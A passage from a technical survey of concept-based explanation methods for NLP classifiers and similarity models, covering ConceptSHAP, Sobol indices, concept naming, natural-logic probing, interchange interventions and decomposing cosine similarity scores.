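ConceptSHAP applies Shapley values to a different quantity. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, score each concept by how much it helps to recover the model's accuracy over a whole dataset. For a set S of concepts, they define completeness as

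η(S) = (accuracy using only S − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

To measure the first accuracy, they rebuild the embedding with a small trained network, as HI-Concept later did. The importance of concept i, out of m concepts, is

sᵢ = ∑ over S of [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The factor in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. These are the only scores that satisfy four conditions, which include adding up to the total completeness and giving equal scores to interchangeable concepts.

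Yeh and colleagues designed ConceptSHAP partly for concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose an entailment model predicts a contradiction whenever exactly one of the two sentences is negated, and half of all first sentences and half of all second sentences are negated, independently. The two concepts are negation in the first sentence and negation in the second. Knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the model's output, so each has a completeness of 0 alone, while the pair has a completeness of 1. ConceptSHAP gives each concept a score of 0.5. Averaging gradients would give both a score of zero, because negating one sentence has the opposite effect when the other is negated.

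The text experiment used film reviews and a small convolutional network, not a transformer. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Since the model's accuracy was about 90% and chance is 50%, the concepts alone gave an accuracy of about 89%. The concepts' scores were 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. These add up to 0.90, not 0.97, so the calculation probably involved some approximation.

Yeh and colleagues also added phrases typical of each concept to the end of test reviews. Phrases from the first concept, whose most frequent word was "worst", lowered the average positive score from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases from the second, a milder negative concept, lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the second concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, and they suggest that this is because it helps with weakly negative reviews that the first misses. A concept with a high ConceptSHAP score therefore does not necessarily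 have a large effect on any particular prediction. To explain a single input, one would replace η(S) with the model's score when only the concepts in S are kept, as in the example with A and B.

Four concepts have 16 subsets, but 20 have more than a million, and the definition asks for a separately trained network for each one.

### COCKATIEL's sensitivity indices

To score its concepts, COCKATIEL multiplies each strength by a random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, runs the rest of the model and records the output Y. After many repetitions, it estimates the total Sobol index of concept i:

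Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance of Y as Mᵢ changes with the other masks held fixed, averaged over the values of those other masks. An unused concept gets a score of zero. Interactions count towards every concept involved, so the indices can add up to more than one.

With a linear head and contributions c₁, c₂ and so on, the index reduces to cᵢ² / ∑ⱼ cⱼ². It is 16/25 for A and 9/25 for B. The table compares all the scores for the example.

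| Score | Linear head: A, B | With interaction: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 3 | 1.5, 5 |
| Gradient times input | 4, 3 | 6, 5 |
| Drop in score on removal | 4, 3 | 6, 5 |
| Shapley value | 4, 3 | 5, 4 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.64, 0.36 | 0.61, 0.40 |

Squaring removes the sign, so the index cannot distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. If B lowered the score by 3 instead of raising it, its index in the linear case would still be 0.36. Squaring also exaggerates differences. Contributions of 6, 3 and 1 make up 60%, 30% and 10% of their sum, but their indices are 78%, 20% and 2%. This may partly explain why Jourdan and colleagues found that three concepts had nearly all the importance for each class in RoBERTa, and a single concept did in a simpler recurrent network.

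COCKATIEL splits RoBERTa inside the head, at a point where only one linear layer remains. If Y is the class score before it is converted into a probability, gradient times input would rank the concepts by size in the same order as Sobol indices. It would also show whether each concept raises or lowers the score, and it would need no sampling. Sobol indices are more useful when the model is split at a lower layer.

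### One input or a whole class

Gradient times input scores a concept on a single input. There are several ways to combine these scores into one for a class, and they measure different things. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues take the highest value of φᵢ among all training texts that the model assigned to the class. By this rule, a concept with a φᵢ of 5 on one text in a thousand and 0 on the others outranks a concept with a φᵢ of 3 on every text. Averaging would rank the second concept higher, but a concept with a φᵢ of 3 on half of the texts and −3 on the rest would average zero.

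Fel and colleagues instead measure each concept's prevalence (how often it is the most important concept for an input) and its reliability (how often the model is right in those cases). For an image classifier's "lemon" class, the texture of the peel was the main concept in 90% of images. When the main concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the model was right only 40% of the time. The same counts could show which concept is most often the main one when an entailment model wrongly predicts "entailed".

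ConceptSHAP also has a version for one class, which measures accuracy only on examples of that class, but this doesn't explain single predictions either. Scores for single inputs may be less useful to readers than expected, though. When Poché and colleagues had a language model guess a classifier's outputs, adding these scores did not seem to help if the language model had already seen class-level scores.

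### Four ways to name a concept

**Most activating words.** Poché and colleagues pick the five words that give a concept its highest strength, and also the five that give it its lowest if strengths can be negative. For a model that recognizes professions from short biographies, one concept's words were "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel". Another's were "faith", "elizabeth", "henry", "kelly" and "london", which are harder to sum up. The published formula runs each word through the model by itself. This works poorly for sentence pairs because no single word can activate a concept such as "the second sentence adds a detail".

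**Example texts.** A person can name a concept by reading the inputs or passages in which it is strongest. COCKATIEL helps by highlighting the words that contribute most to the concept. The names of its film review concepts, such as "middling movie" and "technically good/interesting movie", were chosen by hand, and Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that another reader might choose differently. When the inputs are sentence pairs, the reader can see both sentences together.

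**Matching to a list.** In their second method, Poché and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to propose labels for the task and example sentences for each label. Each concept then received the label whose sentences activated it most. (The description uses the mean activation, but the formula uses the maximum.) Every concept gets a label, even if nothing on the list fits.

**Written descriptions.** A language model can also read the examples that activate a concept most strongly and describe what they have in common. This is the most popular method for sparse autoencoders, and it uses the most compute per concept.

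*ConSim* compared the first and third methods by testing which names helped a language model to predict a classifier's outputs. When GPT-4o-mini made the predictions, the five top words helped most on all four datasets and for all five classifiers except the standard T5. On IMDB film reviews, its predictions were worse with the labels from o1 than with no explanation. About half of the differences were statistically significant. In a smaller set of tests, two Gemini models also did better with the words.

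The result is a good reason to start with the words, which take almost no effort to produce. It is weaker evidence about descriptions in general, because o1 wrote its labels without seeing what activated the concepts. Poché and colleagues think descriptions based on activating examples are probably easier to interpret, but they did not test them. Their judges were language models, and every task took a single text as input.

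### Names that justify the prediction

LACOAT does give examples to ChatGPT, which writes its descriptions. When Yu and colleagues also gave ChatGPT the predicted label, it justified the label whether or not the label was correct. They mention this in one sentence and give no figures, so it is unclear how often it happened.

In one of their examples, BERT labelled a negative film review as positive, and the review's cluster contained both praise and complaints. ChatGPT, which was not given the label, reported no clear relation between the sentences, and this was a useful warning. Yu and colleagues then replaced "laughing" with "kidding" in the review, which corrected the prediction. This moved the review to a different cluster, whose sentences ChatGPT described as negative opinions and criticisms. If ChatGPT had been given the first prediction, it could easily have picked out the praise and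 presented it as the reason.

A description written to fit a label is evidence about the label rather than the concept. It resembles the plausible but unfaithful justifications that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. Stronger language models will probably describe clusters more accurately, but if a label is wrong, a more fluent justification would make the error harder to detect.

The human evaluation suggests that people may not reward honest descriptions. Annotators found that the cluster itself helped them understand the prediction in 44 of 50 cases, but the written description helped in only 17, and in only one of the 22 cases where the prediction was wrong. A describer that always gave a reason might well have been rated higher.

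It is therefore safer to name concepts before looking at any prediction, and to show the underlying examples next to the name. Withholding the predicted label from the person naming the concept only partly helps, because they can easily guess a prediction of "negative" from five negative reviews. Researchers can also test a name by giving it to someone who has not seen the examples and asking which new texts should activate the concept.

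### Interpreto

Until recently, anyone who wanted to try these steps had to combine several software packages. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source Python library that extracts activations from a transformer, finds concepts, names them and scores them. The library offers 15 ways to learn concepts and three ways to interpret them: top vocabulary items, top activating examples or words, and labels from a language model. It scores a concept's importance with the gradient or gradient times input. Its Shapley and Sobol methods do not yet work on concepts, only on input words.

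A demonstration by Poché and colleagues shows how weak automatic labels can be. They extracted 20 concepts from 100 news articles with a small Qwen model and prompted GPT-4.1-nano to give them short but distinctive labels. Five of the first ten were "Proper Noun Indicators", "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". A reader could not tell these concepts apart by name. Poché and colleagues note that labels depend heavily on the prompt and can also be too specific to be useful. When a concept makes no sense, the problem may be in the model, the concept space or the label, and they know of no way to determine which.

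## What explains a judgement about two sentences

"The Senate passed the bill" means the same as "The Senate approved the bill" but contradicts "The Senate rejected the bill". Both pairs are about politics and share most of their words, so a topic concept such as "politics" cannot explain why a model judges the first pair equivalent and the second contradictory. To explain either judgement, a concept has to describe a relation between the sentences, for instance that one verb means the same as the other or rules it out.

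Entailment also has a direction. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", but not the reverse. Swapping the two sentences therefore changes the label but not the list of topics in the pair. The embeddings may well contain the information needed to predict the label, since BERT compares the sentences while computing the embeddings. Finding that information and giving it a name that describes a relation is harder.

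### VALC's published examples

Wang and colleagues show VALC's explanations for two sentence pairs from MRPC, three from RTE and eight from QQP. The table lists some of the reasons they give.

| Task | Model's answer | Concept | Words they point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | paraphrase | politics | "Senate", "bitty" |
| RTE | entailed | Europe | none |
| RTE | not entailed | West Asia | "Jihad", "Al Qaeda" |
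| QQP | duplicate | strategies | "sabotage", "oppose" |
| QQP | duplicate | prevention and conservatives | "conservative" |
| QQP | not duplicate | psychology | none |

Topics appear here as reasons for both positive and negative answers. In the West Asia example, Wang and colleagues write that VALC distinguishes between "Jihad" and "Al Qaeda", but a concept that covers both words describes what they have in common. The "strategies" example comes closest to a relation, because "sabotage" and "oppose" have similar meanings, but the reader has to notice this similarity. VALC's output shows only that both words belong to the same concept, which would also be true of two words with opposite meanings on the same subject.

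The concept names are also imprecise. For MRPC, Concept 20 is called "government" in the main text, where it covers "chided" and "tax", but "policing" in the appendix, where its top words include "suspect", "police" and "house".

Wang and colleagues call these interpretations correct, but they report no measurements on sentence pairs. All their measurements are on 20 Newsgroups, M10 and BBC News, where each label is a subject area and a topic could plausibly explain the prediction. The examples do show that VALC can find nameable concepts in texts as short as a sentence pair, which contain few words for an ordinary topic model to use.

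A count of how often each concept is the main one in each class would have been informative. If "politics" is the main concept in 10% of the pairs that the model classifies as paraphrases and in 10% of the others, knowing that a pair is about politics does not help predict the classification.

### A separate mix for each sentence

VALC's formula for phrases can also describe each sentence of a pair separately. For the words from position r to position s, the strength of concept k is

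γₖ(r, s) = αₖ + ∑ wⱼ φⱼₖ

where the sum covers only those words, wⱼ is a word's attention-based count and φⱼₖ is its share of the concept. Wang and colleagues propose the formula for phrases and do not use it to compare sentences. The following comparison is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose there are three concepts, and the words have these shares:

| Word | Lawmaking | Approval | Refusal |
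|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| bill | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| passed | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| approved | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| rejected | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Let each of these words have a count of 1 and "the" a count of 0. The constant αₖ should be left out, because it says nothing about the sentence and can swamp a short one. With 100 concepts and αₖ = 1, three words would add only 3 to a total of 100. For "The Senate passed the bill", the strength of lawmaking is then 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.40 = 2.2 out of a total of 3. The three sentences have these mixes:

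| Sentence | Lawmaking | Approval | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Senate passed the bill | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| The Senate approved the bill | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| The Senate rejected the bill | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The distance between two mixes is half the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. It is 0.03 for "passed" and "approved", and 0.13 for "passed" and "rejected". The comparison also shows that weight moves from approval to refusal in the second pair. If each pair had a single mix instead, lawmaking would dominate both, with 72% in the first and 73% in the second.

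This works only because the concept space includes approval and refusal. If they were merged into a single concept covering everything except lawmaking, "passed" and "rejected" would have identical concept mixes, and the paraphrase would look slightly more different than the contradiction. Wang and colleagues show concepts for politics, policing (or government) and names in MRPC, and these would probably fail in the same way.

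Even with better concepts, a mix of concepts doesn't show who did what to whom. "The Senate sued the company" and "The company sued the Senate" would have much the same mix. The distance between two mixes is also the same in both directions, so it cannot represent entailment, which can hold in only one direction.

In BERT, attention mixes information from the two sentences, which complicates the explanation. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* that a model like BERT can infer the label from the last-layer vectors of a single phrase such as "the kid". Running each sentence through the model separately would avoid the mixing, but it would produce embeddings that the model didn't use to make its judgement.

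### LACOAT on entailment

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that when a task requires reasoning over several sentences, LACOAT's explanation sometimes does not make clear why the model made its prediction, because the reason may be a syntactic or semantic similarity between the sentences. They found it hard to see how an MNLI cluster related to the prediction, and a word cloud of the cluster might not help. Removing the selected concept also changed far fewer predictions on MNLI than on the sentiment or toxicity tasks.

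They suspect that tasks with several input sentences are too abstract to produce clearly distinct concepts. Their counts suggest a more specific pattern. The table shows how many of RoBERTa's 400 clusters had a dominant label, meaning one shared by over 90% of the cluster's members.

| Layer | Sentiment | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 141 | 18 |
| 9 | 352 | 89 |
| 10 | 375 | 120 |
| 11 | 378 | 177 |
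| 12 | 380 | 328 |

For sentiment, the count is close to its final level by layer 9. For entailment, it rises more slowly and nearly doubles in the last layer, as expected if the model has to compare the two sentences before it can classify the pair. Part of the gap may be because MNLI has three labels and sentiment has two, so an MNLI cluster is less likely to reach 90% by chance.

In the last layer, 82% of RoBERTa's clusters and 58% of XLM-RoBERTa's had a dominant label, compared with none of BERT's. BERT's accuracy was 84.0%, close to XLM-RoBERTa's 84.5%, so BERT probably did capture the task, although Yu and colleagues suggest it may not have. Its [CLS] vectors must contain the information that separates the labels, so clustering by distance apparently misses it.

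Even when clusters follow the labels, they may explain little. In the one MNLI example that Yu and colleagues discuss, the model correctly predicts a contradiction, and ChatGPT describes the cluster's sentence pairs as "semantic incongruity". This is close to a definition of contradiction and does not identify the words or facts that conflict. ChatGPT could also have produced this description from the pairs alone, whatever RoBERTa had based its grouping on.

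As a remedy, Yu and colleagues propose using a hierarchy of concepts instead of a flat list. Agglomerative clustering already produces one as it merges clusters. If a cluster of dog breeds merged into a cluster of animals, for example, the tree could help explain why a sentence about a pug entails one about an animal. But such a tree relates clusters across the whole dataset. Explaining one pair would still require matching words in the first sentence with words in the second. Yu and colleagues leave the comparison of hierarchies to future work.

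### Word relation and context direction

Linguists can describe such relations with natural logic, which derives entailments directly from the wording of sentences, without translating them into formulas. *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple version in which the two sentences differ in a single word or phrase. Two properties then determine the label.

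The first property is the relation between the two words. "Raspberries" is narrower than "fruit", because all raspberries are fruit. The second property is the direction of the context, which linguists call monotonicity. The context is a function f that turns a word into a sentence, so f(fruit) could be "I ate fruit for breakfast". The context is upward if f(X) entails f(Y) whenever X is narrower than Y. It is downward if f(X) entails f(Y) whenever X is broader than Y. Negation makes a context downward, since "I did not eat any fruit" entails "I did not eat any raspberries".

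| | From narrower to broader word | From broader to narrower word |
|---|---|---|
| Upward context | entailed | not entailed |
| Downward context | not entailed | entailed |

If the four cases are equally common, knowing only one of the two properties does not help predict the label. A method that scores concepts one at a time could therefore rate both as useless, as with the two negation concepts in the ConceptSHAP example.

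Feng and colleagues use a fuller system with seven word relations, which Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning introduced in 2009. The relations include equivalence ("mom" and "mother"), forward entailment ("cat" and "animal"), its reverse, and alternation ("cat" and "dog", since nothing is both but some things are neither). For example, the premise could be "The child does not love sports" and the hypothesis "The kid doesn't like table tennis". "Child" and "kid" are equivalent, and so are "love" and "like". "Sports" is broader than "table tennis", which is a reverse entailment, but the negation turns it into a forward one. Combining this with the two equivalences still gives a forward entailment, so the hypothesis follows from the premise.

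In the opening example, "passed" and "approved" are equivalent, while "passed" and "rejected" are alternatives. The other words match. The system therefore gives entailment for the first sentence pair and contradiction for the second, and identifies the words responsible in each case.

Feng and colleagues built a model that produces its answers this way. It assigns a relation to each phrase of the hypothesis and combines the relations by fixed rules. They based it on GPT-2, which reads from left to right, so that the vector of an early phrase cannot contain information from later ones. Training rewards the model whenever the combined relations lead to the correct label, even if some of the relations are wrong. In the table tennis example, labelling the verbs as forward entailment and the sports as equivalent would also give "entailed". They use outside knowledge about word meanings to reduce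 such errors. Their method requires training a new model, so it cannot explain an existing BERT classifier.

Rozanova and colleagues instead looked for the two properties in models that other researchers had already trained. They created a dataset, NLI-XY, by inserting word pairs into contexts. Its 5,356 test examples are about evenly divided between upward and downward contexts. They trained linear classifiers to recover each property from the final-layer embeddings of the two inserted words. No context or word pair appeared in both the training and test data. To avoid classifiers that merely memorise examples, they also trained each one on random labels and reported results for the classifier with the largest gap between real and random labels.

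The table covers three models, each tested with and without extra training on HELP, a dataset with many more downward contexts than usual. The last column shows the model's own accuracy at judging entailment on NLI-XY.

| Model | Context direction recovered | Word relation recovered | Accuracy on NLI-XY |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 59% | 84% | 59.0% |
| RoBERTa-large with HELP | 84% | 76% | 80.7% |
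| BART-large | 70% | 64% | 60.6% |
| BART-large with HELP | 73% | 70% | 79.3% |
| BERT-base | 73% | 51% | 49.1% |
| BERT-base with HELP | 73% | 51% | 44.8% |

RoBERTa and BART had first been trained on MNLI, and BERT on a similar dataset called SNLI. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time for the direction and about 40% of the time for the word relation, which has three possible values.

Before the extra training, RoBERTa systematically treated downward contexts as upward, so its answers followed the word relation alone. Rozanova and colleagues conclude that a clear representation of context direction is associated with good performance. The RoBERTa results support this, but those for the other two models do not. BART's accuracy rose by 19 points while context direction became only slightly easier to recover. Context direction was easier to recover from BERT than from the original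 RoBERTa, yet BERT was less accurate.

Two later studies tested whether models use the two properties. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, removed either the directions that such classifiers rely on or everything except those directions, and then checked the entailment predictions. They also describe pitfalls that can hide real effects in such experiments. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (2024) instead changed either the context or the word pair in the input. Models with similar benchmark scores behaved very differently, and the study found biases towards upward contexts and towards ignoring negation. For a model that tends to ignore negation, "negation" would be a plausible but false explanation of a prediction about a negated sentence.

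### Swapping vectors between inputs

The most direct way to look for a relation inside a model is to copy the internal representation thought to encode it from one input to another. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) did this with BERT in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, using MoNLI, a dataset they created. Each of its 2,678 examples replaces one noun with a broader or narrower one, and in 1,202 of them the noun is within the scope of "not". In one example, the premise "The three children are not holding plants" entails the hypothesis "The three children are not holding flowers", but the hypothesis does not entail the premise.

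BERT trained on SNLI was right on 94.4% of the MoNLI examples without negation and on 2.2% of those with it. It had evidently learned the word relations but not that "not" reverses them. SNLI has few examples that could teach this, since only 38 have a negation in both sentences. Adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, to the training data made almost no difference. After further training on some of the negated MoNLI examples, BERT was right on 90.0% of negated examples with nouns not used in that training, and it still scored 90.5% on SNLI.

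To see how the retrained model did this, Geiger and colleagues compared it with a two-step algorithm. The algorithm stores the relation between the two nouns in a variable, then reverses it if the sentence contains "not". BERT might store this variable in any of 36 places, which are the embeddings of [CLS] and the two nouns in each of the twelve layers. Linear classifiers could recover the relation from all of them except [CLS] in the first two layers, so this test eliminated only two places.

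They then used interchange interventions, which work as follows:

1. Run BERT on the plants-and-flowers example and on a second one whose premise has "pugs" where its hypothesis has "dogs".
2. Take the embedding of "dogs" at some layer of the second run.
3. Put it in place of the embedding of "flowers" at the same layer of the first run, and let BERT finish the computation.

The premise has the broader noun in the first example and the narrower one in the second. If the embedding contains the relation between the nouns, the swap should reverse that relation and change the answer from "entailed" to "neutral". A swap between two examples with the same relation should leave the answer unchanged.

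Geiger and colleagues tried a sample of swaps at all 36 places, then chose the hypothesis noun in layer 3 and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples in which every swap between members had the predicted effect. Together these groups make up about 9% of the dataset. Larger groups may exist, since the search was not exhaustive and covered only one place in detail.

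If swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸. That comparison overstates the strength of the result because it treats every swap as an independent coin toss. The largest group includes only 13 of the dataset's 69 narrower nouns, and similar nouns probably respond to swaps in similar ways. The evidence supports the cautious word "partially" in the title.

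Swapping a whole embedding also moves everything else it contains. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the embedding, swaps only a few of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that the swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. In a BERT model that solved the MoNLI task perfectly, the method found coordinates where 100% of the swaps had the predicted effect.

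A further analysis showed that these coordinates could be split into one part for the premise word and another for the hypothesis word. BERT had stored which two words were involved, not how they were related, and must have worked out the relation later. Labelling the coordinates "entailment" would therefore misdescribe what they contain, even though the label would lead to correct predictions for every swap. By contrast, a small network trained to compare two pairs of symbols did store whether the members of each pair were equal, separately from what the symbols were. The swap test alone cannot distinguish a pure relation like this from a record of the two words.

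### Shortcuts and sparse features in 2026

Some properties of a sentence pair depend on both sentences but are not good reasons for a judgement about them. High word overlap, for example, does not guarantee entailment. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents an automated search for such shortcuts and applies it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI.

A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any input. The method keeps patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. For example, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. The method then checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. For the patterns that pass, GPT-4o edits examples to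 remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences, and a second language model checks the edit. A pattern counts as a shortcut if the edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the associated label.

Nine of ten patterns passed this last test for BERT, and six did for RoBERTa. They included the known biases for word overlap and negation, but the patterns that led BERT to predict contradictions did not affect RoBERTa. An association in the training data can therefore explain one model's predictions but not another's. Retraining on groups balanced for the shortcuts raised accuracy by up to 12.58 points on HANS, a set of entailment problems designed so that cues such as word overlap often give the wrong answer.

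When an example contains several of the patterns, GPT-4o's edits remove them together by default, so a drop in probability attributed to one pattern may be due to another. Even so, the patterns have an advantage over VALC's topics as explanations of a prediction, because they can describe the sentence pair as a whole and because Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether the patterns affect the prediction.

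Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could in principle find relational features without being given a list of patterns, but the evidence so far is indirect. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained SAEs on vectors for single sentences and compared the features with known combinations of a role and a word, such as "actor" as the subject. Such features would distinguish "The Senate sued the company" from "The company sued the Senate". Ordinary SAEs matched the known combinations less well than SAEs trained with the combinations as labels. The experiment did not cover relations between two sentences.

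In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), amplifying several attention heads that help to process sentence structure by a factor of 1.5 raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 1B, a small text-generating model, on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%. Random guessing would score 50%, so these heads are at most a small part of what the task requires.

SAE features that appear to be relational also need checking. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that other researchers had selected because they were more active in texts with reasoning than in other texts. Many were better explained as responses to wording that often accompanies reasoning. The study suggests that an SAE can represent a recurring cue with very few features while losing the more widely distributed information behind the behaviour. In an entailment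 model, a feature that is active for most entailed pairs could likewise be responding to word overlap. A pair like the RTE example about Slovenia would be a good test, because the overlap is complete but the second sentence doesn't follow.

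## What explains a similarity score

On STS-B, the model outputs a score, so removing a concept cannot flip a label, and there is no competing class to weigh the evidence against. If the model outputs 3.2 and a user expected 4.5, the user wants to know what accounts for the 1.3-point difference, which a list of the concepts in the two sentences does not explain.

### Choosing a reference point

Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, reviewed ways to explain models with numerical outputs and advised against reusing methods designed for classifiers unchanged. A predicted number has no natural point of comparison like a classifier's decision boundary, so the user has to choose one. They also want an explanation to keep the unit of the prediction. For STS-B, each concept's contribution should therefore be in points on the similarity scale.

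In a linear model with weights wᵢ, the contribution of feature i relative to a reference input x̃ is

Rᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

These contributions add up to f(x) − f(x̃), the difference between the two predictions. BERT's head for STS-B is linear, so the formula also works for concept strengths. Gradient times input is the special case in which every reference strength is zero.

Suppose a model has two concepts, "same event" (E) and "differing detail" (D), and computes its score from their strengths as 1 + 4E − 2D. A pair with E = 0.9 and D = 0.7 scores 3.2. The table explains this score relative to three references.

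| Reference | Reference score | Same event | Differing detail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both concepts absent | 1.0 | +3.6 | −1.4 | +2.2 |
| An average pair (0.5, 0.3) | 2.4 | +1.6 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| A very similar pair (0.95, 0.15) | 4.5 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.3 |

All three explanations are exact, but only the third answers the user's question. In it, the differing detail accounts for 1.1 of the 1.3 missing points. Letzgus and colleagues warn that coarse, uninteresting effects can dominate an explanation when the reference is poorly chosen, as "same event" does in the first row.

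An explanation should state which pair, or which average of pairs, it uses for comparison, not only the reference score, because pairs with the same score can give different contributions. For example, a pair with strengths of 1 and 0.25 also scores 4.5, but the contributions relative to it are −0.4 and −0.9. If the head is not linear, integrated gradients and Shapley values can use the same reference.

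### Measuring effects on a number

For a similarity score, the simplest alternative to counting flipped labels is to measure how much the predicted score changes when a concept is removed. The sign of the change matters for a single pair. Over a dataset, the average absolute change is also needed, because increases and decreases can cancel out. Splitting the scale at 3 would create labels to flip, but it would count a fall from 3.05 to 2.95 as a flip and ignore a fall from 4.9 to 3.1.

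To test a whole concept space, one can compare the model's original scores with those it gives for the rebuilt embeddings. Correlation, the usual measure in similarity research, can be misleading here because it ignores shifts and changes of scale. If the original scores are 1, 3 and 5 and the rebuilt ones are 2, 2.5 and 3, the correlation is perfect, although the most similar pair has lost two points. A better measure is

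R² = 1 − ∑(y − ŷ)² / ∑(y − ȳ)²

where y is an original score, ŷ the rebuilt score and ȳ the average original score. R² is 1 if the concepts reproduce every score and 0 if they do no better than always predicting the average. In this example it is only 0.34. It can serve the same purpose for scores as completeness does for classifiers.

### VALC's similarity examples

Wang and colleagues show VALC's explanations for six STS-B sentence pairs. They explain a predicted score of 0.118 with the concepts "household and daily life" and "tools", and a score of 4.672 with "national security", and describe both explanations as correct. For two other pairs, they point to "cat", "floor" and "garlic" as household words and to "soldier" and "border" as security words.

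Neither explanation accounts for the size of the score. Two identical sentences about a cat on the floor should score close to 5, and a sentence about a cat paired with one about chopping garlic should score close to 0. If every word in both pairs belongs to the household concept, the pairs have the same concept mix, so no rule that computes a score from the mix alone could get both right.

A more generous interpretation is that the low-scoring pair has two concepts because its sentences are about different topics. This could explain why it scores near 0 rather than 1, since a 1 on the scale of Cer and colleagues means that the sentences share a topic. By the same reasoning, the topic of national security accounts for about one point of the 4.672. The other 3.7 points depend on how much the sentences agree about what happened, which a topic cannot describe.

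Concepts could still be statistically linked to the predicted scores, for example if most pairs about security in the dataset have high scores. Linearly regressing the predicted scores on VALC's concept mixes and reporting R² would reveal such a link. Wang and colleagues ran a comparable test for topic classifiers but not for STS-B.

### Splitting a cosine similarity

Instead of explaining a score afterwards, one can build it from features that already have names. Many similarity models, unlike BERT, encode each sentence separately and then compare the two vectors. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is a sum with one term per feature:

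cos(a, b) = ∑ᵢ aᵢbᵢ

If the features are "singing", "two" and "three", then "Two men are singing" could have the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "Three men are singing" the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their similarity is 0.64 + 0 + 0 = 0.64, all of which comes from "singing".

The two numbers contribute nothing to this sum, yet they are the reason that the similarity is not 1. The shortfall from 1 can also be split by feature:

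1 − cos(a, b) = ½ ∑ᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

This gives 0 for "singing" and 0.18 each for "two" and "three", which add up to the missing 0.36. The explanation again depends on the reference, since the shared activity explains why the score is above 0 and the different numbers explain why it is below 1.

Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, point out that similarity depends on the interaction between two inputs, so methods that score each input feature separately are not enough. Applied to the sum above, gradient times input gives "singing" 0.64 in the first sentence and another 0.64 in the second. Together these are twice the actual similarity, because the method credits each word separately instead of crediting the match between the sentences.

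The split is useful only if the features mean something. The coordinates of an ordinary sentence embedding have no names, and rotating both vectors would change every term without changing the similarity. S3BERT (Opitz and colleagues, 2022) divides the embedding into blocks and trains each block so that its similarity across two sentences reflects how similar they are in one aspect of meaning, such as negation, number or who did what to whom. An extra block holds what the named aspects leave out, and another training term keeps the overall similarity close to the original model's. S3BERT gives the two singing sentences a similarity of 0.76. Their shared concepts raise the score, while their different quantities lower it. These aspects are much more relevant to judging similarity than topics are, but a user has to define them in advance, and the individual numbers within a block still can't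 be interpreted.

Two other methods work with smaller units. *iBERT* (2025) builds each word's embedding as a mixture of a few fixed vectors for word senses, then pools these embeddings into a sentence vector. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) is a post hoc method that splits an existing model's word embeddings into learned features and follows them through the averaging that produces the sentence vector. When feature directions overlap, the similarity has a term for every pair of features, so an explanation would have to show pairs of different features. For example, if one sentence contains only a "dog" feature, the other contains only a "puppy" feature, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.8, the similarity is 0.8 even though the sentences share no feature.

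An exact split of a similarity score also reproduces the model's mistakes. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants that differ only in "may be available" and "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. After the negation, the score falls short of 1 by 0.02, so even a feature that detected the negation perfectly could account for no more than that.

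### Embeddings made of yes-or-no answers

In a question-based embedding, each coordinate is the answer to a fixed question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the three questions are whether a text concerns health, whether it concerns politics and whether it reports research, the sentence "A trial found that walking lowers blood pressure" becomes (1, 0, 1). If one text has 100 yes answers, another has 64 and they share 60, their cosine similarity is 60 / √(100 × 64) = 0.75. Each shared yes contributes 1/80 to the score. Every question counts equally, so five similar questions about health together have five times the weight of a single question about negation.

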